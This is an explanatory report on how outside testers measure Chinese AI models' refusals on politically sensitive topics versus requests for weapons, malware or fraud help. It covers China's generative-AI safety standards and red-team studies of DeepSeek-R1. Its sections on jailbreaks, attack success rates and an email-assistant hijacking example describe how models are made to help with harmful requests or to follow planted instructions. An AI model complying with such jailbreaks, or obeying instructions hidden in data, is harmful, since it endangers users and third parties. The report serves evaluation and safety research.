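# Political refusals and hazardous-request refusals in Chinese AI models: what outside tests show

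## The claim and the terms needed to read the tests

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline some requests, and often add filters that block others. Most developers want a model to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud. Chinese rules also require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

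Since early 2025, outside testers have reported that the leading Chinese AI models often decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown or Xinjiang, change the subject, or repeat the government's position. They have also reported that the same models often help with cyberattacks, fraud or weapons, at least after the request is reworded. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described both behaviours in the DeepSeek models it evaluated in September 2025. In the newsletter *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026), who co-founded the American developer Anthropic, relayed a similar finding about a model from a second Chinese company.

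In these tests, a refusal can be an explicit no, a stock evasion, or a reply that the service blocks before the user can read it. A hazard refusal is a refusal to help with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or other serious harm. A political refusal concerns a topic sensitive to the Chinese government. It also includes scripted official answers, because a model that recites the party line is avoiding the question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that an audit that counts only outright refusals can pass a model whose every answer follows the approved narrative. Frank therefore grades answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda) and records outright refusals separately. CAISI uses a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with.

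### The developers and the American tester

Four companies made most of the models in question. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, which performed nearly as well as the leading American systems. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen family. Moonshot AI develops Kimi, whose versions include K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and K3, which the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested in July 2026. Z.ai develops the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI.

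CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, and its tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition and possible "malign foreign influence". This gives it some interest in results that favor American products, so its test conditions need as close a look as its percentages.

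### Three claims that travel together

People who cite the tests tend to merge three claims. The first is that, within a single model, political refusals are stronger than hazard refusals. The second is that Chinese models refuse fewer hazardous requests than American models do, and more political ones. The third, the crowding-out claim, is that political control causes the weakness on hazardous requests, because effort and regulatory pressure devoted to political content reduce the effort developers put into preventing catastrophic misuse. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that describes Chinese models as "easier to subvert" and, in the same sentence, as more likely to push party narratives. Both parts of the sentence compare Chinese models with American ones, but a reader can easily conclude that one causes the other.

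The three need different evidence. To show that a single model resists political requests more strongly than hazardous ones, a tester has to give it both kinds, at similar levels of severity and under similar pressure. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) paired 58 requests for help with political repression with 58 non-political harmful requests of comparable severity. Without such matching, a gap between the two refusal rates may only show that one list of prompts was more severe than the other.

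A comparison between countries also depends on which models stand for each country. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese models with four American ones. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so a random division would produce even the most extreme possible gap one time in 70. The result is decent evidence about those eight models but rather thin evidence about the two national industries. On political topics, Clark discusses an evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that tested models from both countries on sensitive Chinese topics. Clark saw no matching test on sensitive Western topics, which makes it hard to tell repression from cultural fluency.

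Crowding out is the hardest of the three to establish. Models from different countries can differ in their regulatory environment, training data, architecture and developers' choices about safety, and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison across countries cannot separate the effects of these factors. Their stronger experiments compare responses within a single model. The researchers take a request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and change only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same activity happens in Beijing, Washington or an invented town called Kingsport. Any change in the refusal rate is then due to the setting. This cleanly shows what triggers a political refusal, but not whether training the model to refuse political requests weakened the developer's work on hazardous ones. To find that out, one would want to see a developer's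 budgets or compare two versions of a model that differ only in their political training.

### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a very large body of writing. The resulting model can provide a good deal of information about both explosives and Tiananmen Square, and does not consistently refuse to discuss either. It learns to refuse in post-training. The developer trains it on examples of good responses, including refusals, and then adjusts it using human preferences. Annotators rate its outputs, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they rated well. The examples can also come from another model, which is called distillation. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write attacks meant to make the model misbehave and train it to handle them. These methods produce what are usually called model-level safeguards,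 which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as "baked into the model parameters".

Frank's account of post-training separates detecting a topic from deciding how to respond to it. Detection is easy, since political questions can be distinguished from harmless ones in a model's internal states about as easily as food can be from technology. Post-training then attaches a behaviour to the detected topic, such as a plain answer, a refusal or an official narrative. On this account, political and hazard refusals result from the same kind of process, and a developer can train both. Any trade-off between them would come from limited money, staff and attention rather than from the process itself.

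System-level safeguards operate outside the model. A provider can run one classifier over what users type and another over what the model writes, and block whatever either flags. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful test requests, describes filtering as the most common defence in commercial services and recommends combining it with defences trained into the model.

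Studies differ on whether to count a platform's content-filter blocks as refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a set of tests on political influence operations, counts Kimi K3's refusals separately from prompts that Moonshot's service rejected with a content-filter error. Liu and colleagues count blocks by a platform's content review as refusals. Either choice is defensible, but the two studies' refusal percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

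The outer filters matter even more because most of the Chinese models in these tests are open-weight, meaning that the developer has released the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own or rented computers (self-hosting) and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The download includes the model-level safeguards, which a self-hosting user can train or edit away, but not the provider's filters. A test of downloaded weights may therefore produce different results from a test of the same model on the company's website.

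### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A jailbreak is a way of rewording a request, without changing its aim, so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks work because post-training teaches refusal from a finite set of examples, which can't cover every phrasing. Bengio and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which developers train against the attacks they know about and attackers look for new ones. A model may therefore resist every publicly known jailbreak and still fail against one written specifically for it.

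Agent hijacking is a different kind of failure, although news reports often list the two together. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Suppose a woman asks an email assistant to summarise her new messages, as in an example from Invariant Labs (2024), a company that helped develop a test for such assistants. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward her login codes to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to agents receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data in one stream of text, with no firm separation between them.

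The victim of hijacking is the user, who asked for nothing harmful. A high hijacking rate therefore shows that a model is risky to build products on, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would help a user who wants to do damage. It should not count as a failure to refuse hazardous requests.

### How testers score a refusal

A refusal test has three parts: a set of prompts, a grader that reads each response, and a rate. The grader is usually another language model working from written criteria. On plain requests the usual result is a compliance rate, the share of prompts that the model answered. When the tester adds attacks, the result is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks after which the model does what the attacker wanted. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

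ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's response, y is the harmful behaviour that the attacker is after, and the grader c returns 1 if the response exhibits that behaviour and 0 if it does not.

A yes-or-no grade treats a vague paragraph and a detailed plan alike. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) offers a finer rubric, in which a grader records whether the model refused and then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains how these become a score. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores the average of its two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 3 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness give 0.75. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, and a model that is willing to help can still be wrong. CAISI's *Assessment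 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise says that its biology test measures compliance and detail, "not accuracy".

For the cyber test in that assessment, CAISI wrote 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is legitimate and a request without such a purpose would be ambiguous. It put them to each model as written, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the result for whichever worked best on that model. With 30 requests, a single changed answer moves the rate by more than three percentage points. The figure for the best of 30 jailbreaks will normally be higher than the figure for one picked in advance, even if the model is the same.

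Because of differences like these, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. Mazeika and colleagues found that the response length a tester allows could change the measured rate by up to 30 percent under older grading methods. The number of tries also matters. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of working at least once in 25 independent tries. Real tries are not fully independent, but CAISI also saw success rates rise when it repeated each hijacking attack 25 times.

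Graders also make mistakes, and they seem to make more of them on politics. Liu and colleagues compared their AI graders with human coders on whether a model had refused. Across 480 responses, agreement was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frank had AI graders sort responses into eight categories, and they agreed with a human rater only a little over half the time. They also reported political evasion two to three times as often as the human did. Frank had only one human rater, so the exact ratio may not hold up, but the gap is a reason to trust counts of refusals more than grades of propaganda. Refusal counts can also be wrong. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models discuss political figures, notes that its method sometimes recorded a refusal when a model had only said that it did not know the person.

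### What makes a refusal robust

A robust refusal persists when the user rewords the request, switches language or deliberately attacks the model. A model can refuse most plain requests without its refusals being robust, so Liu and colleagues measure the two properties separately. They first count the requests a model refuses as written, then run an automated search, with at most 64 attempts per request, for a rewording that gets the same help. In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, one model refuses 90 and the search breaks 45 of those refusals, while another refuses 40 and the search breaks 4. The first model's refusals are less robust, since half of them fail compared with a tenth of the second's, but it still refuses more requests after the search (45 against 36). Which model is "safer" depends on whether the concern is casual users or determined ones. A refusal that survives the search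 might still fail under a longer one.

If a model responds differently to English and Chinese prompts, the difference could reflect politics or only the change of language. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots are more prone to harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Liu and colleagues added French to control for the effect of language.

The same standard should apply to political refusals, but often it doesn't. CAISI asks its political questions as ordinary questions in several languages, while its hazard tests add jailbreaks. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, because only the hazard tests try to change the model's response.

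## The Chinese standard that sets refusal tests

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. This duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued with six other central government bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, but it would be hard to argue that a popular general-purpose chatbot falls outside it.

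Article 4 sets out providers' duties on content in five paragraphs. The first requires them to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with fake and harmful information. The other paragraphs cover discrimination, commercial ethics, other people's rights, and the service's transparency and accuracy.

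The Measures also say that a provider that discovers a user doing anything illegal with the service must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. This duty would cover someone who uses a chatbot to write malware, but it applies only once the provider has noticed. Penalties for breaking the Measures include warnings, suspension of the service and, where the conduct is a crime, prosecution.

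The numerical targets for developers come from TC260, the committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003, turned the duties in Article 4 into a test with question banks and percentages. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that followed, is numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It keeps most of the procedure and took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies that have to take the test helped write it. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) helped draft the first document, DeepSeek helped draft the second, and Alibaba's cloud division worked on both.

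Neither document is a law, and the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. They matter when a developer files a service, because under TC260-003 the developer should submit a report that grades the service on each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. If it does the assessment itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal review.

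A report may also conclude that the service meets the requirements only in part, as long as the company explains each failure and, where its measures fell short, how it plans to fix them. Under the standard, then, missing a threshold doesn't automatically keep a chatbot off the market. The regulator decides, using the document as a reference. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published English versions of both documents, writes in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that it is unclear how far companies rushing to release new models will follow the standards.

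### The 31 risks and their order

Both documents use the same list of 31 "safety risks", in five groups. The first group is content that violates the socialist core values, and its eight entries run in this order:

1. incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
2. endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
3. incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
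4. promotion of terrorism or extremism
5. promotion of ethnic hatred
6. promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography
7. spreading false and harmful information
8. other content that laws and regulations prohibit

The next three groups list nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and endangering someone's health. The last group, for sensitive services such as medical information, lists grossly inaccurate content and useless content.

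The standard takes the order of its five groups mostly from the 2023 Measures. The groups follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 one by one, and the first group closely repeats the article's wording. Listing subversion before terrorism therefore doesn't show that the drafters ranked it higher. A risk's place within a group also has no effect on the test, which sets the same minimum number of questions for subversion as for pornography.

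A July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group examined political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. According to a monthly newsletter from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the study found that these requirements have become increasingly embedded in the standards. It also found that the safety frameworks treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, which leads to restriction or removal before publication. The list of risks supports the second finding, since it puts harming the national image in the same group as promoting terrorism.

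The word "increasingly" is harder to support from these two documents, because the eight entries in the first group are almost word for word the same in 2024 and 2025. The main change came earlier, when TC260 turned the general language of 2023 into quotas and pass marks. Any later increase would have to be in other standards or in how officials apply them.

### Building the question banks

The developer writes its own test questions in three banks and must update each bank at least once a month. Under the 2025 standard, the banks must also cover every language and medium the service supports.

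The largest question bank is used to sample the model's ordinary answers. It must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. The second bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum in the general bank | Minimum in the must-refuse bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 400 | 160 |
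| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none |
| Rights of other people | 7 | 140 | none |
| Reliability of sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none |
| Sum of these minimums | 31 | 1,130 | 340 |
| Required size of the bank | | 2,000 | 500 |

The developer can fill the gap between the last two rows with whatever questions it likes, so the political share of the test can vary widely. Three of the 17 risks in the must-refuse bank are plainly political: subversion, the national interest and image, and separatism. Because each risk requires 20 questions, these three are guaranteed at least 60, a lower minimum than discrimination has, and could account for as many as 220 in a bank of exactly 500.

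The third bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A model that refuses every question about China would therefore fail. To pass, it has to answer many questions about Chinese politics and history without including any of the listed risks, and the obvious way to do that is to follow the official account. This probably helps to explain why outside testers so often see scripted answers as well as outright refusals.

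The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no keyword minimum for the other three groups of risks.

### The pass marks

With the banks ready, the assessment under GB/T 45654-2025 runs as follows.

1. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the general bank, put them to the model and read the answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
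2. They draw at least 1,000 questions from the same bank for a technical check with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. The pass mark is again 90 percent.
3. They draw at least 300 questions from the must-refuse bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent.
4. They draw at least 300 from the must-answer bank. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

TC260 set the same percentages in 2024, though it split the technical check into one sample for keywords and one for classifiers. The 95 and 5 percent refusal limits were in the main text in 2024, but the 2025 standard lists them only in an appendix of reference methods. Its main text keeps the 90 percent mark and a general rule that the model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others.

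Take two invented models, each tested on samples of the minimum size, whose developers have the rest of their paperwork in order.

| Check | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, read by people | at least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 975 |
| Clean answers, checked by software | at least 900 of 1,000 | 945 | 980 |
| Refusals on must-refuse questions | at least 285 of 300 | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
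| Refusals on must-answer questions | at most 15 of 300 | 12 (4%) | 24 (8%) |
| Result | | passes | fails |

Model B gives fewer risky answers than Model A and more often refuses the questions it should, but it fails because it also refuses too many ordinary questions. A good score on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. Model B's developer would have to reduce its refusals on, say, Chinese history without letting any forbidden content through, which takes more careful training than adding refusals.

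These checks measure something different from most of the outside tests. Assessors don't have to reword a question after a refusal or try a jailbreak, so a pass shows only that the model refuses plain requests. Neither document defines a refusal, and the company that wants to launch the service may write the questions and grade the answers itself. A 95 percent refusal rate reported on a private question bank therefore can't be compared with a figure from CAISI.

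Both documents define "model-generated content" as the model's original output, before any other processing. A developer therefore can't reach the 90 percent mark by filtering the model's answers afterwards and has to train acceptable behaviour into the model itself, which matters for anyone who downloads a Chinese model. The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type, so live chat services also have filters outside the model.

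### Weapons, malware and loss of control

TC260-003 mentions these dangers in a single sentence. Providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and be cautious about systems that may be able to deceive humans, self-replicate or modify themselves. They should also focus on the risk that someone uses generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

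The sentence is in chapter 4 of the document, among the general provisions, while the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. So a developer doesn't have to grade itself on this sentence in the report it files, and the sentence has no question quota or pass mark.

The 2025 standard omits the sentence and never mentions weapons, malware or self-replication. It does include ordinary computer security measures, such as checking a model for backdoors and watching for injection attacks, but these protect the service and its users from attackers and don't stop a user from getting help with an attack on somebody else. The word *anquan* in the title can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET's translators chose "safety" because, they say, the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse.

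A developer could still put weapons questions into its banks, where they might fit under terrorism, national security, endangering another person's health, or the catch-all entry for prohibited content. But these entries don't closely match such questions. The terrorism entry, for example, covers promoting terrorism, which a plain request for the synthesis of a nerve agent doesn't do. A developer that read the list narrowly could leave such requests out and still comply.

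Even if the question bank includes hazardous requests, a model could help with all of them and still pass. Suppose a must-refuse bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 questions under terrorism, and the developer makes all 20 requests for help with an attack. A random draw of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that helps with every one and refuses everything else will score about 96 percent, and will pass in roughly 19 draws out of 20. The standard isn't especially lenient towards hazards, since a model that answered every question on separatism could pass in the same way. But a model that answered every question on all three political risks would miss about 36 refusals and clearly fail. Because the pass mark averages over very different kinds of harm, it is a poor test for dangers where even one useful answer could be unacceptable.

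### What is advisory and what is binding

China's fullest official treatment of catastrophic misuse is in a separate series of documents, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 is advisory, and the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary.

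Framework 2.0 is much more specific about weapons than the refusal standard is. Sheehan and Singer report that it warns that knowledge of how to make missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons could spread beyond control, and that extremists might obtain it through AI systems that look up documents. One remedy it proposes is to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. For open-weight models, this has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because a user can train away a refusal more easily than they can add knowledge the model never had.

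The framework also covers loss of human control, with suggestions such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the risk that criminals will more easily train "malicious models". Its only proposed remedy for these risks is that developers strengthen their assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to the next, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

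How much this matters depends on whether the advice becomes binding rules. Sheehan and Singer expect that to happen much faster in China than in the United States. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer also note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

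Developments in 2026 fit this account fairly well. On 14 September, the committee released a third version of the framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also calls for vigilance about models that have begun to improve themselves, in case the speed and direction of progress escape human control. The framework's stated aim is to build consensus on good practice, so this version is advisory too.

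Binding rules have moved in other directions. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability, which Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes as fault-based for software such as chatbots. A claimant has to establish that the provider was at fault, as well as that harm occurred. The court's official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe. Liability could eventually give companies a reason to test for dangerous misuse, but only through lawsuits brought after harm has occurred.

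*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also started to build a state-led safety benchmark for AI models, and names data leaks and hallucinations as concerns. There seems to be no binding Chinese rule from 2026 that requires a model to refuse a set share of requests about weapons or cyberattacks. A developer preparing a chatbot for launch therefore has percentages to meet on subversion and discrimination but only general advice on nerve agents. This doesn't necessarily mean that work on subversion and discrimination displaces work on nerve agents.

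### Services in China and weights released abroad

The filing duty applies to services rather than models. Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Access through a programming interface counts as a service, so a company can't avoid the rules by selling to other software developers instead of running its own chatbot. If a service offered in China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

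The Measures do not mention model weights. Nothing in the text suggests that a Chinese company would need to assess or file anything if it published weights only for users abroad and ran no public service in China. The same applies to an American firm that downloads the weights and serves customers in the United States.

In practice the two are hard to separate. A company that offers a chatbot in China and releases the same model abroad has already trained it to pass the Chinese test, and the downloaded model keeps that training. TC260-003 required any provider that built a public service on another company's foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath, to choose one already filed with the authorities. This gave open-weight developers that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt their models a commercial reason to file them. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but a business that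 builds on downloaded weights still has to get its own service through the test, and a model that already gives acceptable answers about Chinese politics saves it a good deal of work.

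## Tests of DeepSeek-R1 by security firms and researchers in early 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two security firms published tests of it on January 31. One of them, Cisco, reported that researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security company Cisco had bought, tried to get R1 to help with 50 harmful requests and succeeded with every one. That 100 percent success rate is probably the best-known number about the safety of a Chinese model.

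### Fifty requests under attack

The researchers drew their 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automated attack on each one. The 100 percent attack success rate means that the attack found at least one working jailbreak for every request. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

Probably only a few of the 50 requests concerned weapons capable of mass harm, because HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, covers many kinds of harm. Besides chemical weapons and malware, it includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, defamation and ways to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

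The team attacked five American models in the same way. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* listed their scores. Its figure of 26 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like a typo, because Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36 percent.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
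| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | open | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 26% | 13 |

Llama refused two more requests than R1. If the two models were equally vulnerable, both of those refusals would still come from Llama about one time in four, so the test can't reliably distinguish them. The gap between R1 and the closed models is much harder to attribute to chance. But the two open-weight models, R1 and the American Llama, came last, so open release could explain the ranking at least as well as nationality.

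No refusals in 50 requests also doesn't mean that R1 would never refuse. Suppose that under this attack R1 would still refuse a share *p* of all HarmBench requests. The chance of drawing 50 at random and seeing no refusals is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

R1's true refusal rate under the attack could therefore be as high as about 5.8 percent, or roughly 23 of the 400 requests, which is still very low. This upper bound applies only to this attack and this set of requests.

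Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for this. The comparison scores are also evidence that cheap training isn't the full explanation, since Llama and GPT-4o came from companies with far larger budgets and did almost as badly. Cisco also had a commercial interest, as it sells AI Defense, a product that uses a similar testing method, and its report advised businesses to buy third-party guardrails.

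### Why the result says nothing about plain requests

Cisco didn't report how R1 responded to the 50 requests without the attack, so its 100 percent attack success rate doesn't show how often R1 refuses harmful requests made directly. A model could score 100 percent under attack whether it normally refuses all such requests or none of them.

Other accounts of the result tended to omit this condition. Fortune (2025) did mention jailbreaks, but described the 50 requests themselves as "common 'jailbreak' prompts". A Chinese research team, whose own evaluation comes later in this section, wrote that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, without mentioning the attack.

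*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's behaviour, tested four open-weight models on 200 HarmBench requests, first as written and then with jailbreaks that R1 had generated. A classifier, Llama-Guard, flagged the harmful responses.

| Model | Harmful responses, plain requests | Harmful responses, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
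| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 0.5% | 73.0% |

Gemma gave harmful responses to 1 of 200 plain requests, and R1 to 60. Under attack, the two models gave them at nearly the same rate. The attack results alone would make R1 look no worse than the other models, while Gemma would look safe on the plain requests alone.

The plain requests show a weakness in R1, which gave harmful responses to 46.4 percent of those about chemical and biological weapons or drugs and 42.5 percent of those about cybercrime. V3, the general-purpose model R1 was built on, gave harmful responses to only 3.6 percent of the chemical and biological requests. Both models come from the same company and are subject to the same Chinese content rules, so those rules alone can't explain the difference. The extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model is a likelier explanation. *DeepSeek-R1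 Thoughtology* calls the result unsurprising because R1 had not undergone extensive safety training.

In other tests, R1 gave harmful responses well under 100 percent of the time, but more often than OpenAI's models did. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found that 12 percent of responses from a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 were unsafe, compared with 1.2 percent from OpenAI's o3-mini. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a comparison of reasoning models, tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update. Harmful prompts succeeded 30.0 percent of the time when the testers asked plainly and 39.6 percent when they used a set of known jailbreaks. The figures for OpenAI's o3 were 5.8 percent and zero. R1's attack success rate was therefore about 40, 73 or 100 percent, depending on the attack and the version.

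In a safety statement in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that jailbreaks can make the model produce dangerous content. It rates the model's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is compatible with Cisco's result, since GPT-4o complied with 43 of Cisco's 50 requests. DeepSeek also says R1 reaches a "superior standard" when combined with the company's risk control system, which isn't included with the downloaded weights.

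### Enkrypt AI's five tests

The other firm that published on 31 January, Enkrypt AI, sells software that detects and blocks threats to companies' AI systems. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers five tests of R1, each with its own method.

Enkrypt AI ran five tests on R1 and rated its risk "high" on all of them. To get harmful content, the testers hid a request inside a story or used a more advanced attack that adjusted its wording to the model's replies, and they succeeded in 45 percent of tests. They also asked for malicious software in several programming languages and counted 78 percent of attempts as successful. R1 gave dangerous information in response to 13 percent of questions about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The other two tests found biased output in 83 percent of attempts and toxic language in 6.68 percent.

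The firm's press release led with the largest ratio in the report, claiming that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content. On the same test, R1 was 6 times as vulnerable as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. These ratios imply that attacks succeeded about 4 percent of the time against o1 and 18 percent against GPT-4o. For malicious code, R1 was only 1.25 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o, and on bias it was similar to both OpenAI models.

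The report doesn't give the number of prompts behind any of these percentages. The 13 percent figure could mean 13 of 100 or 2 of 15, so readers can't calculate a margin of error like the one for Cisco's test.

The sample responses also call into question what the graders counted as a success. The example of insecure code is a program that stays in memory after it finishes, an old technique that ordinary DOS utilities also used. The example for the weapons test explains how sulfur mustard damages DNA, which is textbook biochemistry rather than instructions for making the gas. In a third example, the testers asked for a blog post on persuasion in terrorist recruitment, and R1 wrote in the introduction that the post was meant to help counter such recruiters. These examples don't show that R1 was safe, and the worst responses may have been unfit to print. But if the samples are typical, the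 percentages include many responses that a careful grader would not have counted.

### Anthropic's bioweapons questions

Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. On 5 February 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other the company had tested, and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information. He didn't think that current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but thought they might be within a year or so.

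Amodei did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked, what the scores were or which DeepSeek model it had tested, and he gave no example. There are decent reasons to keep bioweapons questions secret, but publishing the number of questions would not have revealed them. Amodei also runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and argued in the same interview for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Some Chinese commentators drew attention to this, and one WeChat account, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

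In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives about a test of 24 expert-level questions on biological weaponisation that specialists had rated as concerning (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. With so few questions, R1-0528's true refusal rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere between about 5 and 37 percent. But if the models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 12 would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100.

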